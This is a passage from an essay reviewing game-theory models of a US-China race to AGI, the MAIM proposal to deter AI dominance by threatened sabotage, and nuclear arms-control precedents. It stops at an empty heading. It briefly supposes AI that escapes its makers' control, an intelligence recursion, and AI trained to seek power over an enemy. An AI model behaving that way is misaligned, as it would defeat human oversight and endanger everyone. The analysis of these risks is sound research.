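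Fearon doubts that AGI will create a strong motive for preventive war between nuclear powers, since a state that fell behind could still retaliate. In the example's terms, the shift in power would be small, and war might do more damage than the whole prize is worth. Smaller attacks would bring less harm on the attacker and so are more tempting. Mueller mentions cyberattacks and assassinations, but notes that attacks small enough to conceal may also achieve less. A raid that only delays the rival's project leaves the attacker with the same problem a few years later, probably with a more hostile rival.

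Desperate leaders sometimes attack despite poor odds. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, and Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate.

### When racing is the best choice

Other models leave out war and describe how much risk competitors will take to finish first. The best-known early one is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Disaster becomes more likely as the teams become more numerous and more hostile to one another. Surprisingly, it can also become more likely when the teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is level with a rival has a strong reason to skip precautions.

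Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states racing to introduce a powerful but dangerous military technology. They found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, object that Armstrong and colleagues did not explain why competitors choose to invest in the race at all. In their own model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build it first. The model has four quantities:

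- *A* is what the first country to build AGI gains.
- *B* is what the other country gains, mainly by adopting AGI later.
- *x* is the chance that a country that holds back still finishes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- *c* is the expected cost of catastrophe, which both countries bear if either of them accelerates.

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, an increase of 0.5 − *x*. Finishing first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*. The temptation to race is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the result depends on whether this exceeds *c*.

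If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the temptation is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The table shows one country's expected result for shared costs of 1 and 3.

| Choices | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| I race, you hold back | 7 | 5 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |
| I hold back, you race | 3 | 1 |

When *c* is 1, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 5 instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. When *c* is 3, it is a Stag Hunt. If both hold back, neither gains by switching to racing, so restraint is stable. Racing is stable too, because a country that expects its rival to race gets 3 by racing and only 1 by holding back.

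So a greater danger makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because each country also needs enough confidence that the other will hold back. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice when the chance that the rival will do the same is greater than 2/*c*. At a shared cost of 3, a government must think its rival more than two-thirds likely to hold back. At a cost of 20, anything above 10 per cent is enough. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes the same point about confidence without a formal model, and argues that agreed warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence even if the two governments never trust each other.

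Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), also call AI competition a Stag Hunt, but part of the gain they see in cooperation is preventing mistakes, such as escalation after one side overestimates the threat from the other. Rivals can share an interest in preventing such mistakes even while they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma over who builds AGI first. A hotline might therefore succeed even if a limit on AI development would fail.

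The RAND model depends heavily on the assumption that the cost *c* is the same whether one country races or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added danger. Suppose the expected cost is 3 with one racer and 6 with two. A country facing a racing rival then gets 1 by holding back and 0 by racing. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the rival does. Whether a second racer adds that much danger depends partly on how AI might cause a catastrophe. If the main risk is losing control of a system, two hurried projects are probably more dangerous than one.

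### What repetition adds

Countries make this choice repeatedly, and they can watch each other and change course. This allows a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, in which both countries hold back until one cheats, and then both race permanently. Abraham and colleagues adapted this idea to a game that ends when AGI arrives, which may happen in any round.

Suppose that *c* is 1, where a single choice leads both countries to race, and that both earn the same from ordinary AI in the meantime, whatever they do. A country that cheats gains an advantage worth 2 if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Afterwards both race, so it can expect to bear the shared loss of 1. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, cheating gains 0.2 on average and loses 1, so restraint holds. If the chance is 60 per cent, cheating gains 1.2 on average, which exceeds the loss, so restraint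 fails.

A round here is the time a country needs to detect cheating and respond to it, so the parties have to check more often when AI progresses faster. Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving within a year. If the parties check yearly, cheating is the better choice. If they check every three months, the chance of AGI arriving between checks is about 20 per cent, cheating gains only about 0.4, and the agreement can survive.

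Countries are unlikely to earn the same from ordinary AI whether they race or hold back. If two restrained countries earn more from it than two racing countries, and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, restraint is the better policy in the model. But if a country can make large profits by racing while the other holds back, cheating becomes more attractive. Repeating the game doesn't sustain restraint if both countries know which round will be the last. Each would cheat in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

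*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, reaches a gloomier result. It starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which China and the United States would grow fastest by cooperating, but sabotage each other instead. Repeating the game, which favours peace in some other models, makes the competition worse in this one, as does adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intend.

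### When the size of the catastrophe cancels out

In the RAND model, a big enough danger can make restraint stable. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, even the prospect of global ruin will not slow it. Two states are close to deploying AGI worth *V*. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe, and the loser then gets a share *S* of its value. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*, whoever caused it. The expected results are:

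- Deploy first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Let the rival deploy: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), a threshold that does not depend on *D*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *π* is 0.5 and the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0. The threshold is then 20, far less than the AGI is worth. The last row of the table adds a possibility that Tan's comparison leaves out.

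| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I deploy first | −10 | −460 |
| I wait and my rival deploys | −50 | −500 |
| I wait and my rival also waits | 0 | 0 |

A state's payoff is 40 higher if it deploys first than if it lets its rival deploy, however terrible the catastrophe. Yet the expected result of deploying is negative in both columns. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of *V* in which a state deploys even though it expects to lose. This range runs from 20 to 120 when *D* is 100 and from 20 to 1,020 when *D* is 1,000, so a worse catastrophe creates more situations in which states deploy against their own interests.

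The last row shows that catastrophe cancels out only if the rival will deploy whatever the first state does. If the rival might also wait, the size of the catastrophe matters again. With *D* at 100, waiting is better if the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to wait too, but with *D* at 1,000, just over 8 per cent is enough. At 10 per cent, for example, waiting gives −450 and deploying gives −460.

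The RAND model has the same feature. Against a rival that is certain to race, racing gains 2 whether the shared cost is 1 or 3. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the period before a race begins, when each side can still choose restraint, whereas in a race already under way the rival's acceleration is the default. This is reasonable if the rival is about to deploy and nothing can persuade it to stop, but it does not prove that governments are already in that position. Tan observes that the race between China and the United States sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. That fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that leaders did not believe the warnings.

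The cancellation also holds only if waiting does not make AGI safer. Elsewhere, Tan assumes that the chance of safe AGI rises with the time spent on safety research. Suppose the rival is certain to deploy, but waiting gives it a little more time for that research, which raises the chance of safe AGI from 50 to 55 per cent. With *D* at 1,000, the expected payoff is again −450 for waiting and −460 for deploying.

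A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has the opposite incentive. If it puts its own chance of success at 50 per cent and its rival's at 40 per cent, and *D* is 1,000, the advantage of going first grows from 40 to 140. Those who most fear a catastrophe may then hurry the most. Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of several AI companies, who have justified joining the race by saying that others would be less careful.

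Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, because otherwise it would only raise their estimate of *D*. This conclusion has the same weakness, since a disaster that frightened both governments could make each think the other more likely to wait. The table shows that when *D* is large, even a small chance that the other will wait can be enough to make waiting the better choice.

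One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. With *D* at 100, a guaranteed share of about 45 per cent for the loser would raise the threshold to the level that is best for the two states together. But this runs into the commitment problem again, because the winner would have to hand over the share after gaining a decisive advantage, when nobody could force it to.

The other remedy is a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to remove the problem completely. Tan admits that nobody could afford this when *D* is the damage from global ruin, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help. A deposit scheme between states would also need an institution to hold the money, and one strong enough to keep a forfeited deposit.

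### Inspection that helps an attacker

In all these models, restraint is easier when each side can see what the other is doing. But Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the information that proves a state is keeping its word may also help an enemy attack it. A state will accept inspection only if the inspection reveals enough to reassure the other side but not so much that it endangers the state. For many weapons, no form of inspection does both. They found evidence of this trade-off in disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War.

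Inspection can prevent an arms control agreement by exposing a state's military weaknesses. Suppose two equally strong states divide a prize worth 1 in proportion to their chances of winning a war. An arms race would reduce each state's payoff by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4. A treaty would avoid that loss, but if inspectors revealed where one state's forces were weak, its chance of victory might fall from 0.5 to 0.35. That state would then prefer the arms race, which gives it 0.4, to the treaty, which gives it 0.35. It would accept lighter inspection that reduced its chance only to 0.45, but lighter inspection might miss cheating.

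Because of this trade-off, Vaynman and Volpe (in Kreps and colleagues) place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. AI is spreading through the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors would have to look almost everywhere, and an enemy could learn where to strike from the algorithms and training data they saw. The problem would be smaller if inspectors could confirm a few facts, such as how much compute a project had used, without seeing anything else.

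Transparency can also be dangerous when it reveals how close a rival is to success. Tan expects good monitoring to calm the early part of a race, because a state that knows its rival is years away has time to be careful. Near the end, though, a state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out its own unsafe system first. In Tan's model, the race can therefore be most dangerous when uncertainty about a rival's progress ends, whereas Kreps saw that uncertainty as the main danger.

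### What the numbers leave open

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. In the RAND model, restraint is rational only when the shared danger outweighs the temptation to race and each government has enough confidence in the other. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the paper's sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, which holds that outsiders can verify and audit limits on developing and deploying AI.

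No model can establish how large the danger or the temptation really is, because the same algebra applies whatever values are assumed. Ding's view that countries gain most by spreading technology implies that the second country to build AGI would gain almost as much as the first. If *B* rises from 2 to 8 in the RAND example, the temptation to race falls from 2 to 0.5, and restraint becomes stable at a much lower level of danger. Someone who expects the winner to take everything would instead set *B* near zero.

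The models also treat each country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their countries' AI companies, although a company may race for profit when its government would rather slow down. They also assume that the two governments agree about the risks. Suppose either Washington or Beijing puts the shared cost at 3 and the other puts it at 1. The government that sees less danger will race whatever its rival does. The more worried government, if it knows this, will race too, because holding back alone would leave it with 1 instead of 3.

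## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

A government that fears a rival's AI project can race, hold back, or threaten to sabotage the project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, centres on the threat of sabotage. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They predicted that rivals would respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and that this prospect would deter such bids. They named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

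The paper's other two parts are nonproliferation, or keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, and competitiveness, or keeping one's own country from falling behind. Most of the debate has been about MAIM, the only part that would restrain the great powers themselves.

### The four steps of the argument

1. A state will see a rival's bid for a monopoly on superintelligence as a threat to its survival.
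2. It can observe the rival's project in time to act.
3. It can disable the project at a tolerable cost.
4. Every state knows this, so none will make the bid.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the first step holds whether or not the leading state keeps control of its AI. If it keeps control, it could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure Russia or China. If it loses control, even its allies are in danger. The most alarming moment would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and a lead of a few months could become very large. Fearon's point about nuclear retaliation counts against the first step, since a country with nuclear-armed submarines that are safe from attack might fall far behind in AI and still survive.

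Hendrycks and Khoja base the second and third steps on the present state of the industry. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Possible attacks range from covert interference with a training run, through open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres.

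In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney tests the argument by supposing that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, about 60 per cent that its attacks would then delay American AI by at least six months, and about 60 per cent that the United States would then back down instead of fighting. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's guesses, but even if each step were 80 per cent likely, the chance of all three would be only about 50 per cent.

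Delaney also distinguishes predicting that states will behave this way from recommending that they should. A government could believe the prediction and still try to escape the arrangement, for instance by moving its AI projects underground.

### Measures to keep sabotage from becoming war

Hendrycks and his co-authors expected states to consider sabotage whatever anyone recommended, and proposed measures to make it less dangerous:

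- Governments tell one another which kinds of AI project would provoke an attack.
- They prepare an escalation ladder, a series of responses that begins with small, covert ones, so that the other side has a chance to stop.
- Companies build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill few people.
- States avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as preparation for a bid.
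- Over time, inspections and checks on the location of chips replace some of the spying.

### What spies could see

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either power could observe enough of the other's progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, he points out that spy agencies can track chips and data centres more easily than new algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less hardware than its American competitors. Research is also spread over many companies and sites, and an agency that can watch a rival's progress can usually steal from that rival too.

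An intelligence agency could miss a bid for dominance or raise the alarm over an innocent project, such as a national cloud service that needs many chips. Suppose one large project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and the agency judges 90 per cent of projects correctly. Out of 1,000 projects, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A government might attack anyway, because missing a real bid could be fatal. Its rival can reason the same way and so has a motive to strike first.

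Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments without any doctrine would misjudge one another just as often, and might go straight to a large attack. They are right that the race is the source of the danger, but a government that has prepared sabotage plans and announced its willingness to use them is more likely to act on a false alarm.

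### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has offered an intelligence recursion as an example of a red line, an act that would provoke sabotage. David Abecassis objects to this choice in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that AI already helps with AI research and its contribution grows smoothly, so a company could fully automate that research in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers don't have to aim for this, since a model that improves at programming in general will probably improve at AI research too. If a recursion took only days or weeks, rivals would also have no time to respond.

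Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by shutting down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would recognise a national blackout as an attack, while a company automating a little more of its research each month is much harder to recognise as a threat.

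Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Governments could observe these more easily and would have more time to act, but they would also have to delay some of the benefits of AI, since the same chips run useful services.

### How an attack might escalate

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), soon criticised the original paper in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They warned that governments would study one another's AI projects with near-paranoid intensity and might create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the aggressive act, and that sabotaging the attempt is self-defence. They expect other governments to come round to this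 view, arguing that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The victim of an attack may not accept that it was defensive. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the United States' 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja admire would therefore also apply to a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI company. China's leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. An escalation ladder helps only if the victim sees a small attack as a warning, which is less likely when the targeted data centres also serve its economy and armed forces.

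Another difficulty is that MAIM works only if governments already believe in it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a state will slow down only if it expects an attack, and it will expect one only if it knows that its rivals regard advanced AI as a mortal threat. A government that does not know this may continue what it considers ordinary research until the first attack.

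### Projects that are hard to reach

A state could protect its AI by burying data centres, spreading the work over many sites or improving computer security. Even without such measures, an attack might achieve little. MIRI observes that developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model after interference with a training run. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Rehman and colleagues doubted that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

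Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against every kind of attack would be slow and expensive, leaving less money for research. They argue that a rival that did so anyway, while refusing inspection, would reveal hostile intentions. But a government also has innocent reasons to protect its AI, including keeping it from terrorists, which is an aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Delaney suggests that a country that wants MAIM to work should stop short of the highest of five security levels, which could keep out the best-resourced foreign states. Its companies would then have to stop terrorists while leaving Chinese or American spies a way in.

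The reply also depends on how developers build AI today. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers surpass today's most advanced AI without giant data centres, so sabotage could slow progress for a time but probably not stop it permanently. If projects became resistant to covert attacks before then, states could sabotage them only with missiles, and MAIM would be at its most dangerous.

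### Stopping a programme and punishing an attack

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. They argue that MAIM does not need a force able to retaliate, and that sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who carried it out. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas the United States, China and Russia all have them.

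The fourth step of the argument matters most, because the other three could all be true and a state might still try for dominance. Rehman and colleagues explained that a state has little to lose by defying the threat, because the programme it risks losing is the same one it would give up by obeying.

In a simple example, a bid for superintelligence costs 10 and brings nothing if saboteurs stop it. The table shows how high the chance of successful sabotage must be before the bid is no longer worthwhile.

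| What happens to a state whose bid fails | Success is worth 100 | Success is worth 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It loses the project | 90% | 99% |
| It loses the project and suffers punishment costing 100 | 45% | 90% |

The more a state expects to gain from superintelligence, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter it. Yet MAIM's premise is that the gains are enormous. A state can also try again after being sabotaged. If saboteurs stop nine attempts in ten, it has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts.

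A threat of nuclear retaliation can deter even if the retaliation is quite likely to fail. In Tan's formula for a nuclear first strike, suppose that the attacker loses 10 units by striking and has a 90 per cent chance of destroying all the enemy's weapons. If any surviving weapons could do no harm, a prize worth about 11 units would justify the strike. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000, the prize would need to exceed 122. A one-in-ten chance of retaliation is therefore a strong deterrent, but a state may still be tempted to pursue AI dominance if sabotage has the same chance of failing to stop it.

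MIRI concludes that states would probably have to threaten targets beyond AI, which would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment and make it more dangerous. However, the same essay notes that leaders often dislike risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the gamble looked good on average.

Hendrycks and Khoja also defend a more modest claim, that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats could steer it away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection, and its reaction would show rivals what kind of opponent they faced. This is plausible, but a slower race with continual sabotage falls well short of the restraint that the original paper predicted. It resembles the outcome in Root's model when two countries fail to cooperate. Abecassis reports that players in tabletop exercises often settled into the same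 pattern, with both sides sabotaging each other while still advancing.

### Restraint and resilience instead

Michael Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes almost the opposite policy. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. A breakthrough in programming, for example, would not immediately produce tested medicines or finished weapons. If so, no single moment would give one country complete dominance, and rivals would have no good reason to attack. He thinks a series of serious but limited dangers is more likely, such as a terrorist's pathogen or an AI system that causes harm by itself.

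Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI and on accidents and misuse. It would also keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most important, it would make its AI industry and whole society harder to cripple, by hiding, dispersing and defending data centres and by preparing hospitals, power companies and other services to work through disruption. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace came from each side's inability to launch a successful first strike.

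In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also take the stabilising developments of the Cold War as their model. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, which may change quickly. Their strategy, which does not depend on winning or slowing the race, aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep future leaders' options open.

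Much of this has a practical advantage over MAIM, since a country can strengthen its own hospitals and data centres without its rival's agreement. Mazarr's plan is better if power shifts gradually. If it shifts suddenly, a frightened government facing a rival's hidden and well-defended data centres would have few choices between doing nothing and going to war. It would also have little reason to trust a promise of restraint, because of the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that a secretive, heavily protected race would end in panic. Mazarr admits that leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts, but judges that neither Washington nor Beijing yet expects a sudden and decisive shift.

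### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is a mistake even for the likely winner. Making AI obey its owners would not prevent misuse, preventive war or a gradual transfer of power to machines. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous, and these are of little use to a country that cannot risk stopping. The benefits of winning are also less certain than they look, because a rival may steal the leader's models or sabotage its projects. A very rapid advance might give power to the AI itself and leave no country in control.

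They express the argument by changing the payoffs of a game in stages. Each row shows what one country gets.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | I race alone | Both race | I hold back alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

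Only the order of the numbers matters. The first two rows are Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the third, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but racing is still the safer choice because the rival might race. Only the last row is a Stag Hunt, so the argument requires both that racing is dangerous and that cooperation brings benefits a country racing alone could not obtain, such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war.

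Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a rival won't necessarily race. In July 2025, they wrote that there was too little government investment and too much open sharing of models for the competition to count as a race to AGI. A country that announced a race could persuade its rival to join.

They are undecided about MAIM. Sabotage might buy time for safety research and negotiation, but it could also create too much hostility for negotiation to be possible. States in such a contest might also train their AI to seek power over an enemy, which could make the AI harder to control.

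### What MAIM needs from diplomacy

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, because states can already spy on and damage one another's AI projects. They regard it as a route to cooperation, because rivals who distrust each other are unlikely to halt voluntarily but might accept inspection if the alternative were sabotage. The same threat could later enforce an agreement.

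MIRI argues that this reasoning is circular. A state needs a convincing threat of attack to obtain inspections, but it cannot make one without inspections to show whether its rival has crossed the line. Spying may provide enough information at first, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but Arnold's doubts apply most strongly at this stage. The alternative is a threat unrelated to AI, which governments would resist as blackmail.

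A state that threatens sabotage would also have to offer to slow its own AI development. Delaney expects the United States to fight back if China sabotaged American AI while rushing ahead with its own, and thinks a settlement is more likely if both slow down. Each would then need to know that the other had slowed down, or it would be tempted to race ahead first. To last, MAIM would therefore need negotiated limits and inspection, with sabotage as the means of enforcement. Delaney recommends research on verification both to those who favour MAIM and to those who would rather the United States raced, because without it neither group could later choose an enforceable pause.

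## Comparisons with nuclear weapons

Hendrycks and his co-authors modelled MAIM on nuclear deterrence, but most people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are thinking of the agreements that rivals reached despite the bomb. People have long looked to earlier nuclear diplomacy for guidance. In 1972 Congress published *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study of the first failed attempt to control atomic weapons, hoping it would help Americans prepare for their next missile talks with Moscow.

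Henry Kissinger helped negotiate the first limits on long-range missiles, and Graham Allison wrote a standard study of the Cuban missile crisis. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), they argue that proposals to pause AI, abolish it or put it under a global body repeat nuclear-era ideas that failed because great powers would not give up their sovereignty. They prefer the kind of restraints that Washington and Moscow later negotiated as equals. They urged Presidents Biden and Xi to begin private talks while only their two countries could train the most advanced models.

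### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a State Department committee asked a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer how to prevent an arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the group's answer, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The group thought inspection alone would fail, so it wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no state would gain a great advantage if the scheme collapsed.

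President Truman had appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch made the plan harsher before presenting it that June. Violators would face swift punishment and could not use a Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet Union would first have to allow a survey of its atomic resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage. Truman's cabinet member Henry Wallace objected that the Soviets held only two cards, their scientific progress and their uranium, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

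Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would destroy all atomic bombs within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

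Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than were necessary to produce it. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and would not admit foreign inspectors, who might have revealed targets for American bombers, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman later described. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and most expected their monopoly to last for many years. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better negotiators would have succeeded, and think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as two powers of equal nuclear and conventional strength or a Soviet government content to be the junior partner.

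The American monopoly is one of the few real tests of whether a leading state will attack to keep its lead. Several generals and newspaper columnists favoured a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for at least threatening one. Truman did not attack. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, this was because the public was tired of war, the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, its planners did not know where the Soviet plants were, and officials thought they had plenty of time. Most of these reasons are practical and may not apply to AI, since a government that could disable a rival's data centres through computer networks would not need bombers or public support.

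One country leads in AI, as one did in atomic technology in 1946, which complicates any staged agreement because it must settle when that country gives up its lead. But AI lacks the shock that made a plan as radical as Baruch's thinkable. His audience had just lived through a world war and seen two cities destroyed, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that AI may provide no comparable example before governments try to control it. However, they judged in 2021 that the great powers were less completely opposed than in 1946 and knew much more about one another.

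### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kissinger and Allison report that, according to an American estimate from that year, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful first strike by the United States. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line, with a backup radio link. Less than two months later, they and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

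The hotline needed no inspectors, because operators could check it by sending test messages. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used it to explain the movements of American aircraft in the Mediterranean before the Soviets could misread them. Both governments have modernised the hotline several times, and it has outlasted nearly all the treaties that followed.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, even though the United States had far more nuclear weapons, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both and neither had to give anything up. AI diplomacy could copy the hotline more easily than any other nuclear precedent, since the leading country and the lagging one both lose if an accident looks like an attack. But the leaders at each end of the hotline commanded the weapons they were discussing, whereas an AI incident may begin inside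 a company, and the government that has to explain it may know little more than the government that is asking. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two groups. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The others promised never to build any and to accept inspection, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The Soviet Union and the United States supported this unequal bargain because every new nuclear state could threaten both.

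A country tells inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much nuclear material it has and where. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the country's records, and leave seals and cameras behind. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, as roughly enough for a first bomb. If that much goes missing in a form that could go almost directly into a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month, because building the weapon would take at least a few weeks. In the RAND model of repeated racing, too, an agreement survives only if the parties check faster than a cheat can finish.

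The inspectors have had mixed results. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. They had checked only what Iraq declared. The agency then drew up a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, though only in countries that accept it. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 showed that the country had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. But detection did not stop the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

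Kissinger and Allison count 186 countries that have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to build nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, since American promises of protection gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own.

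In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, the former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan (2026) doubts that AI could have an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, because nuclear inspectors police a fairly clear line between peaceful and military uses and a dual-use AI model has no such line. The nuclear line is a little less clear than Sullivan suggests, since enriching uranium for power stations is already most of the work of enriching it for a bomb. Inspectors can still measure how far uranium has been enriched, but they have no comparable way to find out what someone will do with an AI model.

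### From SALT to New START

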